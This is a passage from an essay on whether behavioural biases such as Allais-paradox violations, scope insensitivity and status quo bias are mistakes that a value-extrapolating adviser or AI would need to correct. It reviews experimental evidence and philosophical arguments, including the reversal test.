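One version of Allais's problem uses 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, you can have £1 million whichever ticket comes up, or you can have £5 million on tickets 2 to 11, nothing on ticket 1 and £1 million on the rest. Many people take the certain million. The second choice is the same except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing whichever option you pick, and here many people go for the £5 million. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, tickets 12 to 100 shouldn't affect either decision, because within each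 choice they pay the same under both options. Switching therefore violates the principle. Allais thought it reasonable to care about certainty. Savage reconsidered, changed one of his answers and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He could have resolved the inconsistency by giving up the principle instead.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) tested whether other people would react as Savage did. They gave 29 people choices like these. Those who had broken the rule then read an argument for following it, those who had followed it read an argument for breaking it, as Allais would, and everyone chose again. Breaking the rule remained the most common response. The sample was small and the gambles were hypothetical, but Herweg and colleagues report that later experiments with real payments confirmed the result.

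Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used a different design and reached a more favourable conclusion about the rules. They first showed 110 people, mostly students, a series of abstract rules, with coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, people decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision could affect their pay. They were also shown the opposite of each rule, for instance that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. About 85% accepted each standard rule, and about 11% accepted each opposite.

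The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Accepting a rule didn't make them more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be chance. In the last stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could give up the rule, change their choices, do both, or leave everything as it was.

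| Rule | Conflicts | Left as it was | Gave up the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an option you didn't pick shouldn't change your pick | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Make the same choice every time | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Swapping one shared part of two lotteries for another shouldn't matter | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
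| Mixing both lotteries with the same third one shouldn't matter | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Take the lottery with the better chances (dominance) | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| All six rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| The six opposite rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

People settled conflicts in favour of the rule 79% of the time when it was a standard rule, but only 36% of the time when it was an opposite rule. So they weren't simply obeying whatever rule was on the screen. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the changed choices as mistakes by the person's own standards, but they don't conclude that every broken rule is a mistake.

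Their other results make it harder to treat a revision as a person's considered view. They repeated the experiment online with 500 people, using only the rule about mixing lotteries. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. At least some of these revisions must come from inattention or a wish to comply. The online participants also took a test of whether they check an intuitive answer before giving it. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up the rule, while those above average did the two about equally often. If careful thought led people to accept the rule, we would expect the more reflective participants to side with it more often.

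Tiredness may matter too. In a version of the laboratory experiment where people paid $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given rule and 65% at their last.

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original design made the rules look too attractive by presenting them next to absurd opposites. They left out the opposites and called the rules "choice assistants". They also displayed the lotteries so that people could see what each would pay on the same draw, as in the example about regret, and let everyone revise their choices, including people who hadn't accepted a rule at the start. Acceptance now ranged from about 40% to above 80%, depending on the rule. Among violations that could be clearly interpreted from the person's later behaviour, roughly 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Of the roughly half of participants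 who could be classified overall, 24% broke no rules, 24% made only mistakes, and 52% broke at least one rule on purpose.

The two experiments differ in too many ways for us to tell which change had the most effect. Together they show that how often people disown a choice depends on how someone presents the conflict to them. An extrapolator who relies on reflection therefore has to decide what people see while they reflect, and that decision could change which tendencies the extrapolator corrects.

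When two of a person's choices are inconsistent, her own verdict on them indicates which one to correct. If the donor says, after looking at both gifts and without being pressed, that the second should have been larger, her adviser has a reason to raise it and no comparable reason to cut the first. But people can disown a tendency because they are tired or want to please the experimenter, and they can also approve of biased thinking, as the participants who defended the husband did. The test may also be circular, since the attitudes a person uses to judge her tendencies may themselves be biased.

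### Resemblance to a plain mistake

An analyst who doesn't want to depend on people's own verdicts can look for the same pattern in a similar task that has a right answer. Suppose the donor sees pictures of two flocks, one of 2,000 birds and one of 200,000, and guesses that they are about the same size. Her guess is plainly wrong, which makes it more likely that her equal gifts come from the same trouble with large numbers. A well-known experiment by the economist Ryan Oprea applies this reasoning to choices between gambles.

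Bernheim and colleagues examined the method, alongside two others, in experiments with over 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They looked at two patterns that standard economic theory has trouble explaining. One is small-stakes risk aversion, such as taking a certain $14 over a 50% chance of $30, which is worth $15 on average. The other is the common ratio effect. Cutting both chances to a fifth leaves a choice between a 20% chance of $14 and a 10% chance of $30, and more people then take the riskier option. Under the standard theory, cutting both chances by the same factor shouldn't change anyone's preference.

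In half of the tasks the certain amount was a dollar more than the gamble's average payout, and in half it was a dollar less. Someone who cared only about the average would therefore take the certain amount half the time. People who understood the gambles and disliked risk would take it more often.

The first method checks whether people understand their options. Before each choice, participants filled in a table with the chance and payoff of each result. They got 11% of the tables for gambles wrong. When the table was right, they took the certain amount 75% of the time, compared with 67% when it was wrong. The common ratio effect was also larger, at 15 percentage points compared with 8. Since both patterns were stronger when people understood the gambles, this method gives no reason to call either an error.

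The second method treats low confidence in a choice as a sign that it may be a poor one. After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When confidence was 50 or more, they took the certain amount 78% of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 19 points. When it was below 50, they took the certain amount 43% of the time and the effect was reversed. By this method, the absence of the two patterns looks like an error.

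The third method is to compare the tendency with a plain mistake. Bernheim and colleagues made riskless copies of the gambles, replacing a 50% chance of $30, for example, with 0.5 × $30 for certain. Participants only had to work out which option paid more, but they got 24% of these choices wrong, and their errors looked much like their choices between real gambles. They took the option corresponding to the certain amount 64% of the time, compared with 76% for real gambles, and the copy of the common ratio effect was 14 points, compared with 17. Risk aversion can't explain choices that involve no risk, so this method implies that the preference for the certain amount and the common ratio effect are errors in the real gambles too.

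So the same behaviour counts as an error by one method and as the more reliable choice by another. Bernheim and colleagues found that both methods were mostly detecting something other than error, rather than different kinds of error.

Six hundred new participants rated eight possible reasons for their lack of confidence. Four of these would suggest a poor decision, such as not having understood the options or having used a doubtful shortcut. In choices between gambles, one of those four was rated highest, alone or tied, only 22% of the time. Half the time, the highest-rated reason was that the chosen option was risky. These people knew their gamble might not pay off, but they weren't doubting their judgement. In the riskless tasks, where that worry should not arise, a reason that suggested a poor decision was rated highest 52% of the time. So a low confidence rating means different things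 in different tasks. Using a more carefully worded question from earlier research didn't remove the problem.

The comparison with riskless copies of the gambles failed because many participants didn't realise that the copies were riskless. About 12% of the tables they filled in for the copies described a risk that didn't exist. In those cases, people took the "safe" option 71% of the time and showed a "common ratio effect" of 23 points. When they recognised that there was no risk, the figures were 53% and 4 points. Reminders that there was no risk also weakened the patterns in the copies, while the patterns in the real gambles remained strong. Most of the resemblance seems to have come from people applying their ordinary attitude to risk to a task they had misread. Misreading the task was a mistake, but that doesn't show that their attitude to risk is also mistaken.

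A smaller part of the resemblance seems to come from people's doubts about their own arithmetic. In a further experiment with 375 people, researchers varied which option needed a calculation. In one set of tasks, 93% chose the better option when its value was printed as a number, but only 84% did when they had to calculate it and the worse option's value was printed. Disliking that uncertainty cost some of them money here, though it might still be sensible when the uncertainty is real.

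This doesn't prove that caution about small gambles is a genuine preference. Checking people's understanding also misses some errors. In the riskless tasks, about a quarter of the wrong answers came from people who had filled in the table correctly, and the method probably misses more in real gambles, which are harder to assess. But an analyst who finds the same pattern in two tasks has to show that it has the same cause in both before calling it an error in both. If the donor misjudged the pictures, her adviser would still have to find out whether she used any estimate of numbers when choosing her gifts.

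### Unreliable origins

The remaining test concerns how the person came to have the tendency. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate it with someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The trees may still be native to Australia, but she no longer has a reason to think so, because the pill would have given her the belief whether or not it was true. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. Natural selection favours attitudes that help creatures reproduce, so if it shaped our values regardless of whether they were correct, we may have no reason to trust them.

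The test works well for the pill because a belief about trees is supposed to match the facts. It is less clear what a final value is supposed to match. The donor may love birds because her grandmother took her to watch them. That history doesn't show that birds matter, but it gives her no obvious reason to stop caring about them.

Dale and Saad also warn that this reasoning could lead an AI to reject too much. If an AI learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribal instincts, it might also reject other attitudes with the same origin, perhaps including warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. To prevent this, someone would have to tell the AI which of these attitudes to keep, on grounds other than their shared origin.

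The origin of a belief can still matter if the person who holds it cares about that origin. Dale and Saad consider the view that moral facts are whatever our moral attitudes would settle into after fully informed reflection. On that view, someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong might give up the belief on learning how evolution produced it. The origin would then count against the belief because of how she responds to it, so the extrapolator would again be relying on what she disowns.

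## Whether scope insensitivity is an error

The bird donor gives £50 whether a rescue would save 2,000 birds or 200,000, and a well-known survey found much the same pattern among American shoppers. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people at two malls in Georgia about migrating waterfowl that die after landing in ponds of waste oil. The ponds' owners could prevent this by covering the ponds with wire nets, but the cost would raise prices. Respondents wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year for the nets. Each person saw one of three versions of the questionnaire, which differed only in how many birds the nets would save, and about 400 people filled in each version.

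| Birds saved each year | Share of the 8.5 million birds on the migration route, as respondents read it | Mean offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2% | $88 | $25 |

Offers varied widely within each version, so the true average could be almost $40 higher for 200,000 birds than for 2,000. Even then, offers would rise by only about 50% for 100 times as many birds. The averages leave out more than a quarter of the questionnaires, mostly because people gave no figure or wrote zero as a protest.

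Exxon paid for the study after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when government agencies seemed likely to use surveys of this kind to put a price on the damage. The company therefore had an interest in showing that such surveys are unreliable. One of the researchers, Kevin Boyle, later wrote that Exxon hadn't influenced the choice of topics or how the team studied them.

A more important problem here is that some respondents may have estimated what the programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. Many people did this in early group discussions, and the researchers added wording to discourage it. The ponds were the same in all three versions and needed the same nets, so anyone still estimating the cost had no reason to offer more for 200,000 birds.

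That can't be the whole explanation, because other surveys have found similar patterns. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade list several in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999). In four western American states, residents offered only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. In Britain, people would pay 29% more for a road safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries. When researchers described the risk from chlorinated drinking water as 600 times higher, offers to reduce it rose about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Offers often rise with quantity, but far less than proportionally, and the bird survey is an extreme case.

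### Lives saved and lives at risk

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found a related pattern for human lives when they varied the number of people in danger rather than the number saved. In one experiment, 54 students judged two programmes that would bring clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera. Each would save 4,500 people, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. When the students compared each water programme with unrelated projects, such as repairing roads, on average they favoured the programme in the smaller camp more strongly. When asked directly which was better, 44% chose saving lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger camp.

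In another experiment, 162 students decided whether to send a water-purifying plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They chose to send it to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time. These figures exclude students who wrongly thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues think that "a life is a life", so the number of people who remain in danger shouldn't affect the value of saving someone. Some of the students might have had practical reasons for their choice. A small supply of water could start a riot in a large camp, or disease could spread there more easily. But when the students were asked to explain their choices, only one mentioned riots and seven mentioned infection, and several of those seven thought infection was a reason to help the larger camp.

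Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both experiments with 4,799 people in total. They got the original result both times they ran the plane experiment, but in all three attempts at the other, people favoured the larger camp. The original students had answered in 1994, when the refugee crisis was in the news, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a settled concern for the proportion saved should favour the smaller camp under both procedures. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, continues to describe a "profound incoherence" in how people value lives, because they vigorously protect a life when it alone is at risk but value it less when it is one of many. The failed replications suggest that this depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

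### Seeing several quantities together

The bird survey used what psychologists call separate evaluation, in which each person judges one option alone. People usually respond more to quantity in joint evaluation, in which they judge several options side by side.

For example, in a third experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students to imagine running a charity that funds medical treatments. On separate pages, the students read about diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year, and stated how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About 65% set a higher minimum for the deadlier diseases. Their median minimum was 9,000 lives for the least deadly disease and 100,000 for the deadliest. The same students then saw three treatments together, which would save 10,000 of the 15,000, 15,000 of the 160,000, and 20,000 of the 290,000. More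 than 60% now ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only about 16% by the proportion. The two tasks also asked different questions, so we can't attribute the whole change to the side-by-side display.

Kahneman and colleagues give two reasons why seeing several quantities has this effect. It draws people's attention to quantity as relevant, and it gives them a standard for judging whether a number is large. Someone who sees only the figure of 200,000 birds knows that this is a lot, but she would probably have thought the same about 20,000.

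However, even in joint evaluation, people don't value numbers as if they were adding up individual lives. In one set of experiments, Kahneman and Ritov described population declines of different sizes in various animal species, some much better loved than others. A larger decline raised people's ratings of the problem by about the same amount for every species. If people were valuing each animal separately, it would have raised their ratings more for the species they loved more. They seemed instead to form an impression of the species and then adjust it a little for the size of the loss.

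Showing the donor both rescues at once would give her accurate information. But the comparison also suggests that the number rescued ought to matter, so she may raise her offer only because she thinks her adviser expects her to.

### What the offers might mean

Kahneman and colleagues think that most people answer by picturing one typical case. People who read the story about the ponds picture an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and how they feel about that image determines how much they offer. They picture the same bird whether the story mentions 2,000 birds or 200,000, so they offer the same amount.

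They support this explanation with similar behaviour where no moral values are involved. People tend to judge a painful experience, such as holding a hand in cold water, by a typical moment and give little weight to how long it lasted. Adding a period of milder pain at the end can make them rate the whole experience as less unpleasant, although it contains more pain. That looks like a mistake about their own interests. The resemblance alone proves little, because the experiments on gambles by Bernheim and colleagues showed that similar patterns can have different causes. But here the patterns also match in detail. When the length of a painful experience varies from trial to trial, people adjust their impression by a fixed amount, as they did for the animal populations.

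Other people may be paying for the satisfaction of giving. Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity* describes this possibility, in which people spend enough to feel that they have done their duty, and that amount doesn't depend on the number of birds. On this reading, the donor gets what she wants for her £50. But the evidence for this as a general explanation is weak. Baron and Greene (1996) ran 11 experiments for *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, and the results mostly didn't fit the idea that people want a warm glow or think of their answer as a contribution. Nor did they fit the idea that people have a fixed budget for certain goods. Baron and Greene concluded that the type of good is more prominent in people's minds than its quantity. This doesn't rule out that some individuals give for the satisfaction of it.

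The offers also may not be prices. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people use dollar amounts to express an attitude, as they would use a rating scale. In one of their examples, people read about 28 legal cases and nearly always awarded the most punitive damages in the cases where they most wanted to punish the defendant. If the shoppers were doing something similar, "$80" meant roughly "I care quite a lot about birds dying in oil". A person can hold that attitude just as strongly about 2,000 birds as about 200,000. The mistake would then be the extrapolator's, for treating a statement of concern as a decision about how much to spend.

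Finally, people may value each extra life less as the number grows. This is the only reading of the four on which the flat offers reflect people's views about how much numbers matter. The square-root calculation below tests it.

### Whether any single answer was wrong

Each respondent in the bird survey answered only one version of the question, and it is hard to say what the right answer to any version would have been. A household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds hasn't made a mistake, and neither has one that would pay $88 to save 200,000. The insensitivity to scope appears only when researchers compare the groups. One could therefore object that the survey didn't show that any respondent was irrational.

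The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the people who read about 2,000 birds would on average have offered about the same if they had read about 200,000. But the objection is right about individuals. We can't tell from the averages who would have ignored a different number, because some people might have offered more for the larger rescue while others offered less. An extrapolator would have to check each person separately before correcting anyone.

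Offers also need not rise in proportion to the number of birds. At $80 for every 2,000 birds, a household would owe $340,000 a year to save all 8.5 million on the migration route. People have limited money and other uses for it. They may also think about their fair share, as a reader commenting under *Scope Insensitivity* suggests. If enough other people would pay $50 each to solve a problem, someone might decide that she owes $50, even if the problem is very large. Bishop (2018) notes that equal offers are consistent with economic theory if the smaller quantity of a good already gives the person as much of it as she wants.

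None of this easily explains why offers to save birds barely rose with the number of birds. Kahneman and colleagues point out that the sums are too small for lack of money to be the reason, since most households that can afford $80 could afford somewhat more. They also doubt that people had simply had enough of the good. Toronto residents offered almost as much to clean the polluted lakes in one region as to clean every polluted lake in Ontario. If a few clean lakes were enough for them, they would have little objection to pollution in the rest.

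### Small harms and grave ones

People use "scope insensitivity" and "scope neglect" for very different views. Someone who is totally insensitive to scope treats the number of individuals as irrelevant. Someone with diminishing concern thinks every additional individual matters, but less as the total rises. Others hold that no number of small harms can outweigh a grave one, for instance that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one person being tortured. Philosophers call this last view lexical because it works like alphabetical order, where later letters count only if the earlier ones are the same.

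Critics often say that people accept the lexical view only because they can't imagine an enormous number of headaches. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, answers that we are also bad at imagining extreme suffering, especially when we feel fine. He quotes a torture victim who described his pain as "without points of reference". We may therefore underestimate the torture by more than we underestimate the headaches. Critics who rely on our failure to imagine the headaches need to explain why it distorts our judgement more than our failure to imagine the torture.

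Vinding also argues that experiments on scope neglect don't test the lexical view. They vary the number of individuals who suffer the same harm, whereas the lexical view compares different kinds of harm. In his example, someone thinks ugly art is bad, but that no amount of it could be as bad as extreme suffering. It would be odd to say that this person had failed to grasp how much ugly art there could be.

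The reply shows that the lexical view shouldn't be put on the correction list automatically. Someone who holds it can be fully sensitive to numbers in cases like the bird survey, and think that 200,000 deaths in oil are 100 times as bad as 2,000. Vinding also accepts that the number of apparently mild harms matters in practice, because a few of them may turn out to be extreme. But he relies partly on the thought that mild discomfort feels bearable however many instances there are, and we would expect someone to think that if she were picturing one typical instance. An extrapolator could ask whether a person who holds the lexical view would keep it after considering both failures of imagination. If she would, the bird survey gives no reason to remove it.

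### Diminishing concern for the total

Diminishing concern for the total number of individuals alive doesn't justify the flat offers. With most things people care about, the first few units matter more than later ones, and perhaps lives are similar. But even the larger rescue changes the total very little, so the last life it saves should matter almost as much as the first.

Suppose that the value of a world is the square root of the number of people alive in it. This is a strong form of diminishing concern, since a world with four times as many people is only twice as good. Suppose also that 8 billion people are alive and that n of them will die without help. The value of saving them is

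√8,000,000,000 − √(8,000,000,000 − n).

This comes to about 0.01118 for 2,000 people and about 1.11804 for 200,000, so the larger rescue is worth 100.0006 times as much. The square root curves a great deal between one person and 8 billion, but it is almost a straight line over the last 200,000.

The result is much the same for the birds. If we use the 8.5 million birds on the migration route as the total, the larger rescue is worth about 100.6 times as much as the smaller one. Other smooth curves also give a ratio close to 100 unless they bend sharply near the present population. Someone who cares only about whether the population survives should offer very little for either rescue, since neither would make much difference to its survival, so that concern doesn't explain an offer of $80 a year.

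Diminishing concern can produce flat offers only if it applies to the number saved in each rescue. Even then, taking the square root of that number isn't enough. Saving 100 times as many birds would be worth 10 times as much, so people who offered $80 for 2,000 birds should offer about $800 for 200,000. To get from $80 to $88, we would have to raise the number of birds saved to the power of about 0.02, which means almost ignoring the number.

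People's reactions to large death tolls may also reflect which other tolls they have heard about, rather than a settled value. In an article for the British Academy, the psychologist Christopher Olivola suggests that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they know about. Most deadly events kill few people, so a small difference between two small tolls stands out more than a larger difference between two large ones. His model predicts that people in countries where mass deaths are common will react differently from people in countries like the UK. If he is right, the donor's sense of how much worse 200,000 deaths are than 2,000 depends partly on which disasters have been in the news, and she may not want it to.

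### Caring about one's own contribution

A better reply for the donor is that she wants to do her part for wildlife and was never trying to value the number of birds in the world. The square-root calculation doesn't count against this reply, because it concerns the value of a total.

Her adviser can test the reply by splitting the rescue. Suppose the charity divides the rescue of 200,000 birds into 100 rescues of 2,000 and writes to her about each one. If she treats every letter as a new chance to do her part, she will give £5,000, whereas she would have given £50 in response to a single letter about all the birds. The same birds are rescued either way, and few people would want their spending to depend on how the charity divides them.

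She may instead budget £50 a year for wildlife, however many letters arrive. Then she can give 50p to each of the 100 rescues, and the total doesn't depend on how the charity divides the rescues among its letters. Her concern for her own contribution passes this test.

People's answers often fail consistency checks such as the add-up test, which economists use. It says that what someone would pay for two things together should equal what she would pay for one, plus what she would pay for the other once she had the first. Baron and Greene found that people offered less for two goods together than their offers for each one alone would imply. In another study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people would pay $85 for protection from oil spills off Alaska when they considered it alone. When other people first chose an amount for environmental protection in general and then divided it up,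 they gave only $0.29 to the same purpose. A fixed budget could explain why people gave less after thinking about other causes, but an adviser still wouldn't know whether to spend $85 or $0.29 on oil spills. A person who saw both figures would probably want to change at least one of them.

A second test fixes the contribution and varies the number of birds. Another reader of *Scope Insensitivity* proposes asking people how they would allocate a fixed sum that must go to charity. The adviser could tell the donor that her £50 will go to one of two rescues that differ only in how many birds they save. If she cares only about having contributed, she won't mind which one gets the money. That is a possible final value, but it seems unusual. When Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues told students that $10 million would go to one of three treatments, and showed them how many lives each would save, most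 preferred to save more lives.

The strongest candidate for an error is therefore the failure to register the number when choosing what to achieve. Someone who cares about birds and can save 200,000 for the same cost as 2,000 has a reason to save 200,000, and she would normally recognise that reason once she saw the choice. There is a similar case for calling it an error when people's offers change because a charity splits one appeal into many. But a limit on how much of her own money she gives could easily survive reflection, as could a milder form of diminishing concern or the lexical view.

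If the donor keeps to £50 after seeing both rescues and thinking about the 100 letters, her adviser should give £50 to the larger rescue. The answer may differ for an AI of the kind Yudkowsky proposes, which would act on people's wishes without asking them to pay. Her wish to limit her own contribution is very weak evidence of how many birds she would want it to save.

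## Whether status quo bias is an error

The customer who stays with the bank she joined as a student may not have missed anything, whereas the bird donor may have missed the difference between two numbers. She could know the rates and charges at every bank in town and still prefer her own because it is her own. An adviser who wants to correct this preference has to explain what is wrong with it.

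### The same options with a different label

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one question, some students imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose between four investments. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the four, and that switching would cost almost nothing. Each student saw only one version of a question. The table gives the results for this question and for one about the colour of a new car, both with four options.

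| Option | Chosen when it was the current option | Chosen when no option was current | Chosen when another option was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk shares | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk shares | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Silver car | 76% | 52% | 50% |
| Red car | 53% | 22% | 15% |
| White car | 28% | 17% | 9% |
| Tan car | 13% | 9% | 2% |

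Every option did best when it was the current one. Many of these percentages come from only 20 to 50 students, but the pattern also appeared in most of the other questions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarise it with two equations. If N is the share of people who choose an option when nothing is labelled as current, then

share choosing it when it is current = 0.17 + 0.83N

share choosing it when another option is current = 0.83N.

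If two election candidates were equally popular, for example, the one already in office would win by about 59% to 41%. This split could arise if 17% of people always chose the current option and everyone else ignored which option was current, or if everyone leaned slightly towards the current option. As with the bird survey, an extrapolator can't tell from the averages whom to correct.

Many of the students didn't notice the labels. Those who did said a label shouldn't make much difference. After hearing the results, most students accepted that the pattern existed but were a little sceptical that it applied to them. This is some evidence that people reject the bias in choices like these, although no money depended on their answers.

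The same researchers found a similar pattern in real choices of health insurance at Harvard. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 23% of those who enrolled in 1985 or 1986. Only about 3% of employees changed plans in a typical year. But long-standing members had ordinary reasons to stay, since the plan let them choose their own doctor and some newer plans might not have included that doctor. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version that kept this choice, 466 members moved to it by the following year, so these members were willing to change plans when they could still choose their doctor.

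### Which part of the pattern is a preference for the current state

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions online, with 311 Americans in one round and 316 in another. They again found the bias in the questions about investments, a choice between jobs, and a government safety budget. They found little or no bias in the question about cars, where no colour clearly benefited from being the current one in both rounds.

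Their explanation is that people know which colours they like and can change the order just by telling the dealer. In the question about jobs, participants may have imagined the trouble of moving house and making new friends, even though the question didn't mention it. Xiao and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, some of the original effect came from people assuming they had sensible reasons to stay, and the effect is weakest when they have no such reasons.

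Staying with the current option usually also means doing nothing, and people may prefer inaction for its own sake. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two preferences by including cases in which the current arrangement would end unless the person objected. Fifty people chose between pairs of options such as two student loan schemes. When the researchers changed only which option would result from inaction, 72% of the changes in people's choices favoured inaction. When they changed only which option was current, 51% of the changes favoured the current option, which is about chance. That figure rose to 62% when both options required action, so a preference for the current state may still play a part.

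An extrapolator needs to know which of the two preferences someone has. If the bank customer stays because she dislikes filling in forms, an adviser who fills them in for her removes her reason for staying. Her reluctance to act is weak evidence of which bank she would prefer.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect mistaken preferences for the status quo, and they reserve the term "status quo bias" for these. In one experiment they describe, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90% refused to swap. Bostrom and Ord accept that refusing may not have been a mistake, because the students may have grown fond of what they had. They are more interested in judgements about whether a change would have good consequences overall.

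Their main example is a safe and affordable treatment that would raise human intelligence. The test works as follows:

1. Someone judges that raising intelligence would make things worse overall.
2. We ask her whether lowering it would make things better. She will almost certainly say no.
3. She now believes that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than the levels just above and just below it.
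4. Intelligence could have settled at many levels, and few of them are likely to be local optima. It would be a coincidence if we were at one, so she should explain why we are.
5. If she can't, we have reason to suspect that she favours the present level only because it is the present level.

Several kinds of explanation can pass the test, though Bostrom and Ord think that none of them succeeds against raising intelligence:

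- Evolution may have found the best value. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. It is less plausible for a sweet tooth, which was useful when food was scarce and is harmful now.
- Changing may cost more than it gains. The metric system may be better than American units, but replacing every road sign and tool would be expensive.
- The change may be too risky, if the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains.
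- Our duties may be to people who exist or will exist anyway. If so, we may have no reason to create cleverer people in place of the ones who would otherwise be born.

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) adds that the effort of deciding can be a reason to keep the status quo. A cyclist may take the same route every day because looking for a better one isn't worth the trouble. Someone can also pass the reversal test by wanting a change in the opposite direction. For example, the philosopher Michael Sandel thinks parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, so he can oppose genetic enhancement without claiming that the present amount of influence is ideal.

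Failing the test is a reason to suspect an error but doesn't prove one, since a person may have a good reason that she can't put into words. Failing also doesn't show that the proposed change would be good, because someone can oppose a bad idea for a bad reason. The test is less useful for very large changes, because a wide range of parameter values is more likely to contain a local optimum.

### The double reversal test

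Objections based on the burdens or risks of a change can be hard to refute, because nobody can add up all the effects. Bostrom and Ord therefore designed a second test, in which people make an overall judgement about the same change in different circumstances.

Suppose a poison that will cause mild brain damage has entered the water supply, and we can't remove it. A treatment would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and most people would want us to use it. Many years after we use it, the poison is about to disappear. If we do nothing, everyone will slowly become cleverer than people are today, because the treatment will still be working. Should we put more poison in the water to prevent that?

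Almost everyone would say no. But leaving the water alone has about the same result as giving the treatment to people who had never drunk any poison. Someone who welcomes the first result needs to explain why she would oppose the second. In saying no, she has already taken account of the new lessons schools would need, the risks of a cleverer population, and her other worries about consequences.

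The test separates two meanings of "status quo". Poisoning the water would preserve the present level of intelligence, whereas leaving it alone would preserve the present course of events. A person who merely prefers inaction will give different answers in the two cases, even though the outcomes are the same. She could defend this by saying it is worse to alter people's minds deliberately than to let them change. Bostrom and Ord accept that their test doesn't settle such moral objections. An extrapolator would have to decide separately whether those objections are part of the person's values.

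### Nebel's argument about reasons and desires

The reversal tests require a reason to prefer the current state, so it matters what counts as a reason. Many economists and philosophers think that a person's reasons all come from her desires. On this view, a preference is never irrational merely because of what it is for, but it can be irrational in other ways, such as by being uninformed or arbitrary. Nebel argues that requiring preferences to be informed and non-arbitrary does not rule out status quo bias.

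Someone may stay in a badly paid job because she doesn't know what other jobs are like, and learning more could change her mind. But in many experiments on status quo bias, participants knew as much about the other options as about the current one, so we can't expect more information to remove their preference for the current option.

A defender of the desire-based view could add a rule that idealised people don't know which option is current. They would then show no status quo bias, but only because the rule prevents it. John Rawls similarly imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own natural talents. As Nebel points out, Rawls recognised that he was making a substantive moral claim that those talents are morally irrelevant. A rule that hides the status quo likewise assumes that the status quo is irrelevant. It also doesn't explain what is wrong with the bias.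 If someone asks why she shouldn't want so much coffee, telling her that her idealised self is by definition not a coffee drinker doesn't answer her question.

The same objection applies to any list of biases to correct. An extrapolator who includes status quo bias needs a reason for doing so, and can't cite the resulting extrapolation as that reason.

The remaining objection is that status quo bias is arbitrary. On one account, a preference is arbitrary if nothing about its object counts in favour of it. But this account relies on reasons that don't come from desires, so a defender of the desire-based view can't use it. She needs a definition of "arbitrary" that makes no claims about value.

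Artificial distinctions don't seem to explain every arbitrary preference. Philosophers call something "grue" if it is either green and observed before some date, or blue and observed after it. Wanting to collect grue emeralds does seem arbitrary, and the artificial category could explain why. But Nebel imagines Negative Nancy, whose greatest aim in life is to count negatively charged particles. She has no false beliefs about them and doesn't particularly enjoy counting. Her aim seems just as arbitrary, even though negative charge is as natural a category as physics contains.

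The defender could reply that artificial distinctions are only one source of arbitrariness. But "exists now" isn't an artificial distinction like "grue". It depends on when someone is speaking, just as "me" depends on who is speaking. If that made a preference arbitrary, it would also be arbitrary to prefer something because it is better for me.

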